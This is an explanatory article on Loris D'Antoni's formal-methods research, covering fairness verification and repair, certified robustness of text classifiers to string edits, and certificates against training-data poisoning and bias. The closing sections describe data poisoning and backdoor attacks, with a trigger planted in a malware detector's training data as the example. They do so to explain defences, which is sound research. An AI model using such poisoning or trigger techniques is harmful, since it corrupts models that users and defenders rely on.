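# Loris D'Antoni on what formal methods can and cannot guarantee about machine learning

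## Where verification and synthesis fit in D'Antoni's work on machine learning

Loris D'Antoni is a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego who works on formal methods and applies them to machine learning. Formal methods are techniques for stating precisely what a program must do, then either proving that a program does it (verification) or constructing one that does (synthesis). In this work, a guarantee is a proof about one written requirement, called the specification. The proof holds for every case the specification covers but guarantees nothing beyond it. A hiring program proven to hire two groups at equal rates may still choose bad candidates or be unfair by another definition of fairness.

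D'Antoni studied in Turin, earned a doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania in 2015 and spent nine years at the University of Wisconsin–Madison before moving to San Diego in 2024, according to UC San Diego's *“Great Department, Great People!”* (2025). D'Antoni's main field is programming languages. In an interview with Knutson (2023), *Saying ‘grazie’ to a mentor*, D'Antoni described the aim as helping people write "programs that do what people intend them to do", and the core research question as how to get computers to write the programs instead. Machine learning is one of several applications. UC San Diego's faculty page *Loris D'Antoni* lists decision-making software alongside network configurations and personalized education.

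Most of the public record consists of co-authored papers, which state shared positions. D'Antoni's individual statements are brief, mainly interview answers and talk abstracts. In the abstract of a November 2025 talk, *Constraining Chaos*, D'Antoni (2025) wrote that "fluency isn't enough" for language models producing code or mathematics, because the output has to obey strict rules. A project slide by D'Antoni, Berg-Kirkpatrick and Polikarpova (2024) likewise starts from the lack of any guarantee that code from a language model satisfies the user's specification.

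### Proofs, tests and intervals

Suppose a lender's program computes a score s = 2x − y from an applicant's income x and debts y, in some convenient unit, and approves the loan when s is above zero. A specification might be that the program approves every applicant with an income between 1 and 3 and debts between 0 and 1. Verification, or certification, means proving that the program meets this specification. Synthesis means starting from the specification and automatically constructing a program that meets it.

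A tester would try out applicants. A single refusal within the allowed range would show that the specification does not hold, but even a million approvals would not show that it holds, because there are infinitely many combinations of income and debt. In *Towards Verification of Neural Systems*, Lomuscio makes this point about computer vision, where testing is the standard approach but its coverage is inherently limited. D'Antoni described ordinary practice more bluntly in a remark that appears in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *In 2017, society started taking AI bias seriously*: developers take a lot of data, see whether the model works, tweak some parameters and try again until it does.

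Abstract interpretation checks all the applicants together. It runs the computation once on a compact description of all possible values. The simplest such description is an interval, given by a lower and an upper bound. Income x lies in [1, 3], so 2x lies in [2, 6]. Debts lie in [0, 1]. The lowest possible score is therefore 2 − 1 = 1, and the highest is 6 − 0 = 6. Every score in [1, 6] is above zero, so the proof holds for every applicant in the range.

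The method is sound, meaning that the property holds whenever it returns "proved". It is also incomplete, so it can fail to prove something true. If the specification instead required debts to equal income, with both between 1 and 3, the score would be 2x − x = x, which is never below 1, and the program would approve everybody. But the two intervals do not record that x and y are equal, so the calculation pairs the lowest income with the highest debts and returns [−1, 5]. The proof fails because that range contains zero, although no applicant with equal income and debts could score that low. A failed proof therefore does not show that the property is false. Descriptions that track more of the relations between variables fail less often but take more computation. D'Antoni's later systems A3T and ARC, for changes to a model's input, and Antidote, for changes to its training data, all use abstract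 interpretation.

### Proving a decision program fair or unfair

D'Antoni's early research on machine learning used both verification and synthesis on programs that decide who gets a job or a loan. In *Fairification*, his colleague Albarghouthi (2017) wrote that the Wisconsin group had spent about a year on algorithmic fairness as a programming-languages problem, and pointed to ProPublica's reporting on racial bias in courtroom risk-assessment software. D'Antoni told Smith (2017) in *UW-Madison researchers tackle bias in algorithms*, "We're trying to give people the ability to ask about behaviors of an algorithm."

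Fairness between groups depends on proportions in a population, so a proof about individual inputs is not enough. The tool in *FairSquare* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) therefore takes a decision program, a population model, and a fairness condition. The population model is a small program that generates applicants at random and sets how common each kind is.

In their worked example a hiring program looks at the rank of an applicant's college and at years of experience. It hires anyone from a top-5 college, and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank exceed −5. It never looks at ethnicity. In the population model college rank follows a bell curve around 25, experience one around 10 years, and members of a minority attend colleges ranked five places lower on average. The fairness condition is

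P(hired | minority) / P(hired | not minority) > 1 − ε

with ε set to 0.1, so the minority's hiring rate must be more than 90 percent of everyone else's. The example is small enough to check by hand. About 19 percent of the majority get the job and about 9 percent of the minority, a ratio just under one half. The program discriminates without access to the attribute it discriminates by, because college rank carries the information.

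FairSquare translates both programs into one logical formula. The applicants who satisfy the formula, say "hired and not in the minority", form a region in a space with one axis for each random attribute. The probability that an applicant belongs to this group is the volume of the region, weighted by how common each point in it is. Volumes of irregular regions are hard to compute, so the tool uses boxes, because the probability of landing in a box is just the product of one probability per axis. It uses an SMT solver, a program that finds solutions to logical and arithmetic constraints, to find a box wholly inside the region. It adds the box's probability to a running total, then looks for another box that doesn't overlap the earlier ones. The total is always a lower bound on the true probability. Doing the same for the region's complement gives an upper bound. If boxes inside the region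 add up to 0.15 and boxes outside it to 0.80, the true probability lies between 0.15 and 0.20. The tool stops as soon as the bounds on the whole ratio fall on one side of the threshold, which proves the program fair or unfair.

Unlike the interval calculation for the lender, this method produces bounds that converge on the exact value. Albarghouthi and colleagues prove that the procedure eventually settles every question unless a probability expression exactly equals its threshold, though in practice it can take too long.

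The team trained eleven classifiers on a public income dataset to predict high or low salary: four decision trees, four support vector machines (which draw a straight boundary between the classes) and three neural networks. They added two hand-modified versions and paired each of the thirteen classifiers with each of three population models inferred from the same data. The condition required women's rate of high-salary predictions to exceed 85 percent of men's. FairSquare settled 32 of the 39 problems within the 900-second limit.

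| Population model | Proved fair | Proved unfair | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attributes independent | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Bayesian network (attributes correlated) | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Same network with an added constraint | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The 11 in the top row and the 5 and 6 below it count the same eleven programs. Six of them went from provably fair to provably unfair when the population model changed, although the decision programs stayed the same. The top-row result is close to trivial, as the paper acknowledges, because a program that ignores sex cannot treat the sexes differently if no attribute is correlated with sex. The result is useful as a baseline, but it would be a very poor basis for certifying a program as fair.

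These models are tiny. The largest neural networks FairSquare could handle had two inputs and two hidden nodes, and it failed on a network with three inputs under every population model. Two rival tools with exact guarantees did worse on these problems. Each solved three under the plain Bayesian network and none under the constrained one. But FairSquare could not solve one rival's benchmark programs, some of which have thousands of possible execution paths.

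The mathematics does not determine who supplies the population model and the fairness condition. Albarghouthi and colleagues imagined that governing bodies might issue official population models that companies would have to certify their software against. They declined to endorse one definition of fairness and showed only that several fit the framework, including the requirement that similar individuals get similar outcomes. Samuel Drews, a graduate student on the project, asked Smith, "Who decides what's fair?" Drews also asked how anyone could be sure that the formula expresses what they want to prove.

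### Repairing an unfair program

A proof that a program is unfair does not tell its owner how to fix it. In the 2017 remark on trial and error, D'Antoni imagined a magic way to detect bias and then asked, "how do you even fix it?" In the hiring example, the FairSquare team fixed the program by hand, multiplying years of experience by five before subtracting college rank. The ratio rises to about 0.95, and the tool proves the program fair. By the same arithmetic, the share of majority applicants who get the job rises from 19 percent to 87 percent. The employer presumably did not want that increase, but the fairness condition does not limit it.

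In *Repairing Decision-Making Programs Under Uncertainty*, presented at a verification conference the same year, Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews automate the repair and add a requirement to rule out such results. The new program must satisfy the fairness condition and disagree with the old program on as small a share of the population as possible. They call that share the semantic distance.

Their example is a program that hires applicants from universities ranked 1 to 10. One applicant in ten belongs to a minority, whose universities rank five places lower on average. The minority's hiring rate must exceed 80 percent of the majority's, and the original program fails this requirement. The repair may change only the numbers 1 and 10, which become holes for the search to fill.

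The search draws a few applicants at random from the population model and considers every way of labelling them "hire" or "reject". For each labelling, an SMT solver looks for numbers that produce those decisions. With applicants from universities ranked 12 and 17, the labelling "hire the first, reject the second" leads to a candidate rule such as "hire from 0 to 15". A verifier checks each candidate rule for fairness and measures its distance from the original. Some labellings are impossible. For example, no single range can include 12 and 17 but exclude 15. The algorithm records such conflicts and skips every larger labelling that contains one. Fifty applicants allow about 10^15 labellings, but by skipping these the search covered all of them on one decision tree after examining 53,255 cases.

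Three of the candidate programs show why the distance requirement is needed. Hiring only from universities ranked 10 to 15 satisfies the fairness condition, but it rejects everyone from the top nine and disagrees with the original program on about half of all applicants. A range of 5 to 17 is also fair, at a distance of about 0.4. A range of 0 to 15 is fair at a distance of about 0.2, so the algorithm selects it over the other two. Without the distance requirement, all three programs would count as correct, as would one that hires everyone.

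Albarghouthi and colleagues tested the algorithm on three decision trees and three support vector machines that failed the fairness condition. Most models that failed it relied heavily on capital gains, which correlate with gender in the data. Each model used at most three features, and the model and population together took 20 to 100 lines of code, which the authors acknowledge is far below industrial scale. The algorithm found repairs for all six within ten minutes, changing between 3 and about 20 percent of decisions. It used quick random sampling to settle obvious cases during the search, and FairSquare verified the final result.

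That final check makes the fairness of the repaired program a matter of proof. Whether a closer repair exists is less certain. A theorem in the paper states that the search will, with probability at least 1 − δ, come within distance ε of any fair program whose near neighbours are fair too, provided that the number of sampled applicants n satisfies

n ≥ (1/ε) · (4 log₂(2/δ) + 8k log₂(13/ε))

where k, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the candidate programs can label in every possible way. For a range with two adjustable ends k is 2. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05 the formula asks for over 1,300 applicants. The experimental runs with two or more adjustable numbers got through at most 91.

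Minimal repairs have another weakness. Because they change the program as little as possible, they tend to only just satisfy the fairness condition. In the university example, the range 0 to 15 gives hiring rates of about 43 percent for the minority and 53 percent for the majority, a ratio of 0.81, when the required ratio is above 0.80. If the real gap in university rank is six places but the population model uses five, the ratio drops to 0.76 and the repaired program fails the condition, although the proof is still valid for a population with a gap of five.

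## Writing robustness specifications as programs

The fairness conditions above compare groups of people, whereas robustness concerns one input at a time. A program that classifies a film review as positive should still do so after somebody mistypes a letter or swaps a word for a synonym. Pointwise robustness means the prediction for a given input stays the same under every change the specification allows. The set of changed inputs is called the perturbation space.

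For images, a common specification limits numerical distance, so that no pixel may change by more than some small amount. Distance works badly for text. Replacing "movie" with "film" keeps the meaning even though most of the letters change. Replacing "nice" with "mice" changes only one letter but loses the meaning. A verifier can also measure distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers into which neural networks convert words, but a small region around each embedding can only represent replacing one word with another. Deleting or inserting a word changes the length of the sentence, so the positions no longer line up.

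Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, therefore let the user write the perturbation space as a short program:

S = {(T₁, d₁), …, (Tₙ, dₙ)}

Each transformation T has a match condition, which picks out pieces of the text, and a replacement function, which lists what may take their place. The number d is the maximum number of times T may apply. A deletion replaces the matched text with an empty string. With d = 1, a transformation that deletes a stop word (a common word such as "the" or "at") can turn "They are at school" into "They at school" or "They are school". With d = 2, it can also produce "They school". D'Antoni's group later used programmable bias models to specify possible errors in training data in a similar way.

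A specification for the sentence "This house is nice" might allow two transformations. One replaces "nice" with "enjoyable" or "pleasant", and the other swaps two neighbouring vowels. If each can be used at most once, "house" can stay or become "huose", and the last word has three options, which makes 2 × 3 = 6 strings, including the original. The transformations must apply to non-overlapping pieces of the original text, so the "ea" in "pleasant" cannot be swapped, because that word is itself a replacement.

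A model is robust on a text x with correct label y if it returns y for every variant in S(x). The share of test texts for which this holds is the model's exhaustive accuracy. Computing it means running the model on every variant of each text, which proves whether the model is robust on that text. But a short specification can describe an enormous set. For example, allowing up to four deletions and one adjacent-key typo in a text of 300 characters gives 20,252,321,116 variants.

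### A3T: training on the worst variant

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Robust training lowers the loss on the worst string in the perturbation space:

minimise the average over (x, y) of max { loss(z, y) : z in S(x) }

The maximum is hard to compute when S(x) is large. Searching for a harmful string gives a lower bound, since the maximum is at least as high as the loss on any string the search finds. Search works for every kind of edit but can miss the worst string. Covering the whole space with intervals gives an upper bound. The intervals cover every string in S(x), but they also include combinations of numbers that correspond to no string, so the bound can be higher than the true maximum.

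A3T, short for augmented abstract adversarial training, uses each method on part of the specification:

1. The user splits S in two. Zhang and colleagues assigned swaps, deletions, insertions and duplications to search, and assigned adjacent-key typos and synonyms to intervals.
2. A3T searches the first part for the few strings with the highest loss. It either tries every string or uses HotFlip, an existing attack that estimates from the model's gradients which edits will do most damage.
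3. Around each of these strings, A3T builds intervals that cover every substitution in the second part.
4. It runs the intervals through the network, takes the highest resulting loss and adjusts the model to reduce it.

In the example, the search produces "This house is nice" and "This huose is nice", and the intervals around each cover all three choices for the last word.

Allowing several substitutions at once makes the intervals looser. Suppose a two-word text is represented by the point (0, 0), and replacing either word with its synonym changes that word's coordinate to 1. To allow for two replacements, A3T doubles each single move, giving (2, 0) and (0, 2), and takes the triangle with corners at these points and (0, 0). The triangle contains (1, 1), the text with both words replaced. But the intervals around the triangle run from 0 to 2 in both directions, so they also include (2, 2),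 which doesn't correspond to any text.

The loss that A3T trains on can therefore be below the true maximum, if the search misses the worst string, or above it, if the intervals include impossible points. This is good enough for training, which only needs a useful signal about where the model is weak, but a certificate needs a number that is never too low. The loss can be too low even if the search tries every string, because A3T keeps only the worst few before adding the intervals. It may discard a swap that does little harm by itself but the most harm in combination with a typo elsewhere.

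Zhang and colleagues tested A3T by enumeration, so they had to keep the perturbation spaces small. On AG News, which contains news articles on four topics, they allowed two swaps of neighbouring characters and two adjacent-key typos within the first 35 characters. One variant, "yk. company wins granf to st8dy peptides", changed the model's label for a story from science to world news. On SST2, which contains sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, they allowed one swap and one typo anywhere in the sentence. The models for both datasets read text character by character.

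| Training method | AG News: normal accuracy (%) | AG News: exhaustive (%) | SST2: normal accuracy (%) | SST2: exhaustive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.5 | 60.1 | 77.0 | 23.0 |
| HotFlip search only | 86.6 | 84.9 | 71.4 | 34.8 |
| Intervals only | not given | 86.9 | 58.8 | 47.0 |
| A3T with HotFlip | 86.4 | 86.4 | 73.6 | 35.2 |
| A3T with full search | 86.9 | 86.8 | 70.2 | 48.7 |

On AG News, A3T with full search raises exhaustive accuracy by 26.7 points and barely lowers normal accuracy. But search alone comes within two points of that, and intervals alone do equally well. On SST2, the gain is 25.7 points (the paper misprints it as 15.7), and normal accuracy falls by 6.8 points. The model still gets at least one variant wrong for more than half of the sentences.

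The 47.0 percent from intervals alone is 1.7 points below A3T with full search and 11.8 points above A3T with HotFlip, although the paper describes it as much lower than both. Normal accuracy is a better argument for A3T, because training with intervals alone lowers it to 58.8 percent on a task where guessing between two answers would get about half right. A3T also handles insertions and deletions, which its intervals cannot cover because these edits change the length of the text. With one insertion and one typo allowed on SST2, full search raises exhaustive accuracy from 24.4 to 55.2 percent.

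### ARC: certificates for LSTMs

A3T's intervals work only when the network's first layer is linear or convolutional. This excludes recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. In *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) cover the LSTM, a common recurrent network, and produce actual certificates. An LSTM updates a list of numbers called its hidden state after each word, and the final state determines the prediction.

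Their method, ARC (Abstract Recursive Certification), takes the same kind of specification. Suppose the text is "to the movie", and the rules allow one deletion of "to" or "the" and one replacement of "movie" with "film" or "movies". Many of the nine possible strings begin the same way. For example, "to the movie" and "to the film" share their first two words, so ARC computes the hidden state after "to the" once and reuses it.

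Reuse alone leaves too many states in a long text, so ARC also merges them. If it has deleted one of the first two words, either "to" or "the" remains. ARC joins the two resulting states into a box, which has one interval for each number in the state. For example, joining [1, 2] and [10, 12] gives [1, 12]. ARC then feeds the joined box into the next step, together with another box that covers "film" and "movies".

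ARC keeps separate boxes according to how many times it has used each transformation, so that no variant exceeds its limit. In the example it finishes with four boxes, which it joins into one: no change, deletion only, replacement only, and both. The final box contains every state that a permitted string can produce, so if every state in it leads to the correct label, the model is right on all nine strings. This makes ARC sound. Like the interval calculation for the lender, it is also incomplete, because joined intervals such as [1, 12] include values that no string produces. For fixed limits d, the computation grows linearly with the length of the text, while the number of variants can grow far faster.

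How many robust predictions ARC fails to certify depends heavily on how the model was trained. Zhang and colleagues trained LSTMs on SST2 and allowed two stop-word deletions and two synonym substitutions. A normally trained LSTM had an exhaustive accuracy of 68.9 percent, but ARC could certify only 4.6 percent of the test sentences. When they used ARC's own bound as the training loss, exhaustive accuracy rose to 77.0 percent and certified accuracy to 72.5 percent, while normal accuracy fell from 84.6 to 82.5 percent. HotFlip training also raised exhaustive accuracy, to 74.6 percent, but ARC could certify only 4.3 percent of the sentences. Low certified accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model is fragile. In practice, anyone who wants ARC to certify many predictions has to train the model for certification.

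A more precise verifier can certify more sentences for normally trained models. On 100 sentences with up to three synonyms each, an earlier tool called POPQORN certified 28 percent for a normally trained LSTM, while ARC certified 5 percent. But POPQORN took 12.7 minutes per sentence, and ARC took 0.17 seconds.

ARC's speed matters most when enumeration is impossible. For one LSTM, the team raised the limits on duplicated words and synonyms together, from one each to five. Certified accuracy fell from 63.7 to 41.7 percent, and the largest perturbation space grew to about 10¹⁰ strings. Certifying the whole test set took 3.6 minutes on average on one graphics processor.

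The paper also reports that ARC's LSTMs beat the models from A3T with HotFlip by 6.8 and 6.3 points of exhaustive accuracy on two specifications. The leads shrink to 5.8 and 1.3 points against the full-search results in the 2020 paper, and part of the difference may come from comparing LSTMs with convolutional networks.

SAFER, a method by Ye, Gong and Liu, instead samples thousands of random word substitutions and derives a statistical guarantee from them. With two synonyms allowed in longer film reviews, SAFER certified 86.7 percent of them and ARC 79.6 percent. The figures are not directly comparable, because SAFER's certificates hold only with a stated level of confidence. SAFER also covers only substitutions.

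### From LSTMs to a one-layer transformer

Today's language models are transformers. A component called an attention head gives every earlier word a weight and takes the weighted average of their values. Each step therefore depends on all the earlier words rather than on a single state passed from word to word, so ARC's method of tracking states doesn't work for transformers.

In *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024) get around this by computing the average one word at a time. Suppose three words have the weights 1, 3 and 4 and the values 10, 20 and 5. After two words the average is (1 × 10 + 3 × 20) / 4 = 17.5, with a total weight of 4. The third word brings it to (4 × 17.5 + 4 × 5) / 8 = 11.25, the same as averaging all three at once. Only the running average and the total weight carry over, and ARC can put both into boxes. The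 new method, ARC-Tran, also handles the position codes that transformers add to each word. If a deletion moves the second word to first place, ARC-Tran combines that word's embedding with the code for first place.

The team tested ARC-Tran on SST2, allowing up to two duplicated words and two synonym substitutions. Certified accuracy was 64.80 percent, exhaustive accuracy 72.71 percent and normal accuracy 79.19 percent. A normally trained transformer of the same design had a slightly higher normal accuracy, 79.90 percent, but ARC-Tran could certify only 9.06 percent of the test set for that model.

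This transformer had one layer and two attention heads. It left out layer normalization, a standard step that rescales the numbers inside a transformer, because the team had not worked out how to run it on intervals. The word-by-word calculation is slower than ordinary attention, which graphics processors handle as one large matrix multiplication. The experiment shows that ARC's approach can work with attention, but it provides no evidence that the intervals would stay narrow enough through dozens of layers.

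### How far certificates have scaled

Work by other groups suggests that depth is still a serious obstacle. Most of their verifiers allow small numerical changes to embeddings instead of rewriting the text. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) points out that trying every combination of synonyms quickly becomes infeasible. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (2026), Huang, Wei and colleagues improve the bounds for attention but test them on models with at most three attention layers. A single check on a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds, and they cite the limits of current verification techniques as a reason for not trying larger pre-trained models.

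The largest language model with a reported end-to-end result of this kind appears to be GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich certified that the model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same in 20 of 50 test cases. When they compared only the 20 most likely tokens instead of the full vocabulary of about 50,000, they certified 45 of 50. For GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, they certified properties of a single attention layer, which took about 45 minutes per sample.

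Two details considerably weaken the GPT-2 small result. The certificates allow each embedding to change by only about 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest other token, so they do not cover replacing even one word. Part of the end-to-end bound is also an estimate from sampling, multiplied by a safety factor of two. The Munich team calls its certificates sound and found no counterexample in 450 trials, but an estimate with a safety margin does not prove the bound, and the result is not fully deterministic by the standard that ARC meets.

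Ataei (2026) proves in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that finding the exact worst case for one attention head is NP-hard when the embeddings may vary freely within boxes, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. If the specification instead lists the permitted token substitutions, an efficient exact solution exists for a single head. This is encouraging for specifications in D'Antoni's style, which list replacements explicitly. The result does not cover many heads and layers feeding into one another, or edits that change the length of the text.

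For much larger models, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) observe in *Vertex-Softmax* that the available guarantees apply to a filter around the model, a distribution of prompts, a set of tests or a record of the system's actions, and not to the network's own worst case. *CluCERT* (2025) reports certificates against word substitutions for ChatGPT-3.5, but bases them on 1,000 altered samples of each input. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute deterministic bounds for five popular language models. Those bounds describe the possible responses to one fixed prompt, so they don't cover rewordings of it.

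### Who decides that two strings mean the same

All of these robustness certificates assume that every string in the perturbation space should have the same label. In D'Antoni's framework, whoever writes the rules makes that decision, and some of the rules in the experiments are debatable. One SST2 review praises "a dream cast", and the synonym rule turns this into "a dreaming casting". The model's prediction changes from positive to negative, which the A3T paper counts as a failure, though a human reader might also be unsure how to label the new phrase.

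A rule that treats two strings as equivalent when their correct labels differ can do more harm than an awkward paraphrase, because a model that passes certification is then guaranteed to be wrong about one of them. The right rules also depend on the subject. For film reviews, the ARC team wrote a specification that allows repeated exclamation marks, since reviewers often type them. The same rule could change the meaning of code, because in many programming languages a second exclamation mark cancels the first.

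Synonym lists involve the same kind of choice. The ARC team used different lists when comparing ARC with different methods, and *CluCERT* combines the dictionary database WordNet with neighbouring embeddings and specialist vocabularies. Specifying a distance between embeddings does not avoid the problem, because a region of the embedding space has no fixed relation to what sentences mean. *NLP Verification* (2024) calls this mismatch the embedding gap and proposes measuring it with automatically generated rewordings. With explicit string rules, a reader who knows the subject can check the replacements and reject any that change the meaning.

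## Certifying the training process instead of the trained model

The certificates in the previous section start from a finished model. But many models learn from data that strangers supply through crowdsourcing or public websites. Someone who adds false records to that data, an attack called data poisoning, can change the model before anyone verifies it. A guarantee that poisoning won't change a prediction has to cover the learning algorithm as well as the model it produces.

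Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, therefore treat the learning algorithm L as the program to verify. L takes a training set T and returns a model L(T), which predicts a label for an input x. That prediction is robust if

L(T′)(x) = L(T)(x) for every T′ in Δ(T)

where Δ(T) contains every dataset that T might have been without the tampering. Drews and colleagues assume that an attacker may have added up to n items to T, and that nobody knows which ones. Δ(T) then consists of T and every dataset that results from removing up to n items. The clean dataset must be one of these, so if they all lead to the same prediction, the attacker had no influence on it. The proof covers only items that are already in T. It gives no protection against items that somebody adds later.

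### Antidote: one training run for many datasets

The team's tool, Antidote, verifies decision trees. A tree learner picks the yes-or-no question that best separates the labels, splits the data by the answer, and repeats this on each part up to a chosen depth. Each final part, or leaf, predicts its most common label. Unlike neural network training, this process usually involves no randomness.

In the paper's example, the training set has 13 points on a number line, some white and some black. The best question for splitting them is whether x is at most 10. Nine points satisfy it, seven white and two black, and the other four are all black. An input of 5 also satisfies it, so the tree predicts white. If up to two of the 13 points are fake, checking the prediction directly means training on the full set, on the 13 sets with one point removed and on the 78 sets with two removed, for a total of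 92 runs. For 1,000 points and up to ten fakes, it would take about 10²³ runs.

Antidote represents all 92 datasets as the pair (T, 2), the full set with up to two points missing, and runs the learner once on this pair. It computes an interval for the score of each possible question and keeps every question that could be the best. In the example, "at most 10" remains a best question whichever two points are missing. The pair for the first leaf is then its nine points with up to two missing. Removing two black points leaves the leaf entirely white, while removing two white points leaves five white points out of seven. The white share is therefore between 5/7 and 1, always above one half, which proves the prediction for the input 5.

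Ordinary interval arithmetic would give a looser lower bound of 5/9 because it divides the smallest number of white points, five, by the largest total, nine. But removing two white points also reduces the total to seven. Antidote avoids this loss of precision by computing the exact range for the label shares. It also follows only the path that x takes through the tree, so it never has to represent the rest.

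More serious losses occur when either of two questions could be the best. For example, the first leaf has nine points, with at most one missing, and the next question could be "at most 3" or "at most 4". An input of 4 joins the points 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10 under the first question, and the points 0 to 4 under the second. Merging the two cases gives all nine points with up to five missing, which includes many datasets that neither question could produce. Antidote can keep the cases separate, but this takes more time and memory. On black-and-white images of handwritten digits, with trees of depth 3 and up to 64 poisoned images, Antidote proved 52 of 100 test digits robust in 32 seconds on average when it kept the cases separate, and 15 in under a second when it merged them.

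The main experiment used greyscale images of the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The training set had 13,007 images, and a tree of depth 2 classified 97.6 percent of test images correctly. For 38 of 100 test digits, Drews and colleagues proved that 64 poisoned images, about half a percent of the training set, could not have changed the prediction. The proofs took about 800 seconds on average, and each covered more than 10¹⁷⁴ possible training sets. Because the method is incomplete, the other 62 digits may or may not be robust.

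Keeping the cases separate soon becomes too slow for deeper trees. At depth 3, every attempt on the greyscale images ran past the one-hour limit, even with only 0.05 percent of the images poisoned (six or seven images). Grey levels allow many more possible questions than black and white. On the black-and-white images, with 64 poisoned items, the average time rose from half a second at depth 2 to 933 seconds at depth 4. With 128 poisoned items at depth 4, every attempt timed out. The merged version did not time out in any experiment, but at this last setting it certified only one digit.

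### Programmable models of biased data

An attacker is only one reason to distrust training data. A survey may have skipped poor neighbourhoods, or managers may have given women unfairly low ratings. In *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) extend Antidote to such cases. As with the string transformations, the user writes the specification from simple parts, which together form a bias model:

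- MISS allows up to m records to be missing from the data.
- FLIP allows up to l records to have the wrong label.
- FAKE allows up to k records that should not be there, as in the original Antidote.

A bias model can combine several parts, each of which can target a group. For example, up to 1 percent of the women in a dataset may have wrongly received a negative evaluation, while some Black men's records may be missing. MISS can describe infinitely many datasets, since a missing record could contain any values. Retraining on all of them is impossible, but the extended tool, Antidote-P, only needs to count how many records of each label could have been in the dataset.

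Suppose a leaf contains five past applicants, four of whom were hired, so the tree recommends hiring anyone who reaches it. If two records are missing, the true share hired could be as low as 4/7, and if two are fake, it could be as low as 2/3. The recommendation holds in both cases. But if two of the "hired" labels are wrong, the true share is 2/5 and the recommendation changes. A wrong label can shift the share more than a missing or fake record because correcting it removes one applicant from the hired group and adds one to the rejected group.

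Meyer and colleagues tested Antidote-P on three datasets. COMPAS is used to predict reoffending, Adult Income to predict high salaries, and Drug Consumption to predict drug use. The trees were one or two levels deep. The table gives the percentage of test cases that the tool certified when a given share of the training data could be biased.

| Bias model | Dataset | 0.1% biased | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
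|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing records | Drug Consumption | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 85.1 |
| Missing records | COMPAS | 81.9 | 52.9 | 45.3 | 9.2 |
| Missing records | Adult Income | 86.9 | 72.8 | 60.9 | out of memory |
| Flipped labels | Drug Consumption | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 7.1 |
| Flipped labels | COMPAS | 71.5 | 47.8 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| Flipped labels | Adult Income | 72.9 | 70.2 | 34.8 | out of memory |

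A small amount of bias is enough to put many COMPAS predictions in doubt. With bias in 0.4 percent of the training labels, or about 18 of 4,629, Antidote-P certified the predictions for 50.4 percent of White women, 38.8 percent of White men and 0 percent of Black people. The same question separates the labels best in every group, but it separates them less cleanly for Black people than for White women, which leaves less margin for error. The tool's approximations could also have produced the gap, so the team randomly altered the dataset and retrained the tree to find predictions that actually changed. More changed for Black people than for White people, which supports the team's conclusion that the disparity comes from the data.

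The gap depends heavily on which labels the user suspects. If only records that mark Black people as reoffending may be wrong, because of heavier policing, Antidote-P certifies about half of every group at 0.4 percent. From 1.1 percent upward, it certifies 32.9 percent of White people and again no Black people. If only records that mark White people as not reoffending may be wrong, because the police overlooked their offences, the gap nearly disappears and Black men become the most robust group. Both bias models describe unequal policing, and the certificates cannot show which is right.

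### A robust prediction can still be wrong

Meyer and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If the bias model does not match the real bias, the correct dataset may lie outside the specification, so the proofs may not represent the real situation. They also doubt that their three kinds of bias can represent every real case.

Even with the right bias model, a certificate shows only that every dataset in the set would lead to the same prediction, which may be wrong. A tree that gave everyone the same label regardless of its training data would be perfectly robust. On COMPAS, certified predictions were often wrong. When up to 0.05 percent of records could be missing, Antidote-P certified 89.0 percent of test cases, while the tree's accuracy was 64 percent. Even if every correct prediction was certified, at least 25 percent of all test cases had a certified prediction that disagreed with the recorded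 outcome.

The paper goes further than most of the group's technical work by warning that audits of this kind cannot determine whether machine learning is appropriate for a task. It also says that using COMPAS as a test case does not endorse software that predicts reoffending.

### Building neural networks that can be certified

Antidote and Antidote-P certify a standard learning algorithm without changing it. This is much harder for neural networks. Training usually starts from random weights and processes examples in random order, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. Fixing the random seed removes that problem, but training still adjusts every weight over many steps, and an interval analysis must track all these changes as its bounds widen.

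D'Antoni's group instead built new learners designed to limit the influence of any one training example. The certificate applies only to the new learner, not to a network trained in the usual way on the same data. Both of their methods also cover backdoor attacks, in which the attacker changes both the training data and the input. For example, an attacker might add an unusual line of code to harmless programs in a malware detector's training set. The detector learns to associate that line with safe software, and the attacker then adds the same line, called the trigger, to malware.

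The first method appears in *BagFlip* (2022), by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni. It trains many models, each on a small random sample, or bag, of the training data. It randomly changes some features or labels in each bag, and adds similar noise to the input when defending against backdoors. It then predicts the label that most of the models output.

Bagging helps because a small bag often misses the poisoned examples. If 0.5 percent of the training set is poisoned and each bag holds 100 examples, about 61 percent of bags contain no poison. Without noise, a certificate has to allow for each poisoned bag voting for whatever label the attacker wants. At about 0.7 percent, half the bags contain poison, so even a unanimous vote on the original data could be overturned. Noise allows a less pessimistic bound. If the attacker can change only one pixel per image and the learner randomly changes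 many, a bag with a poisoned image looks much like a clean one.

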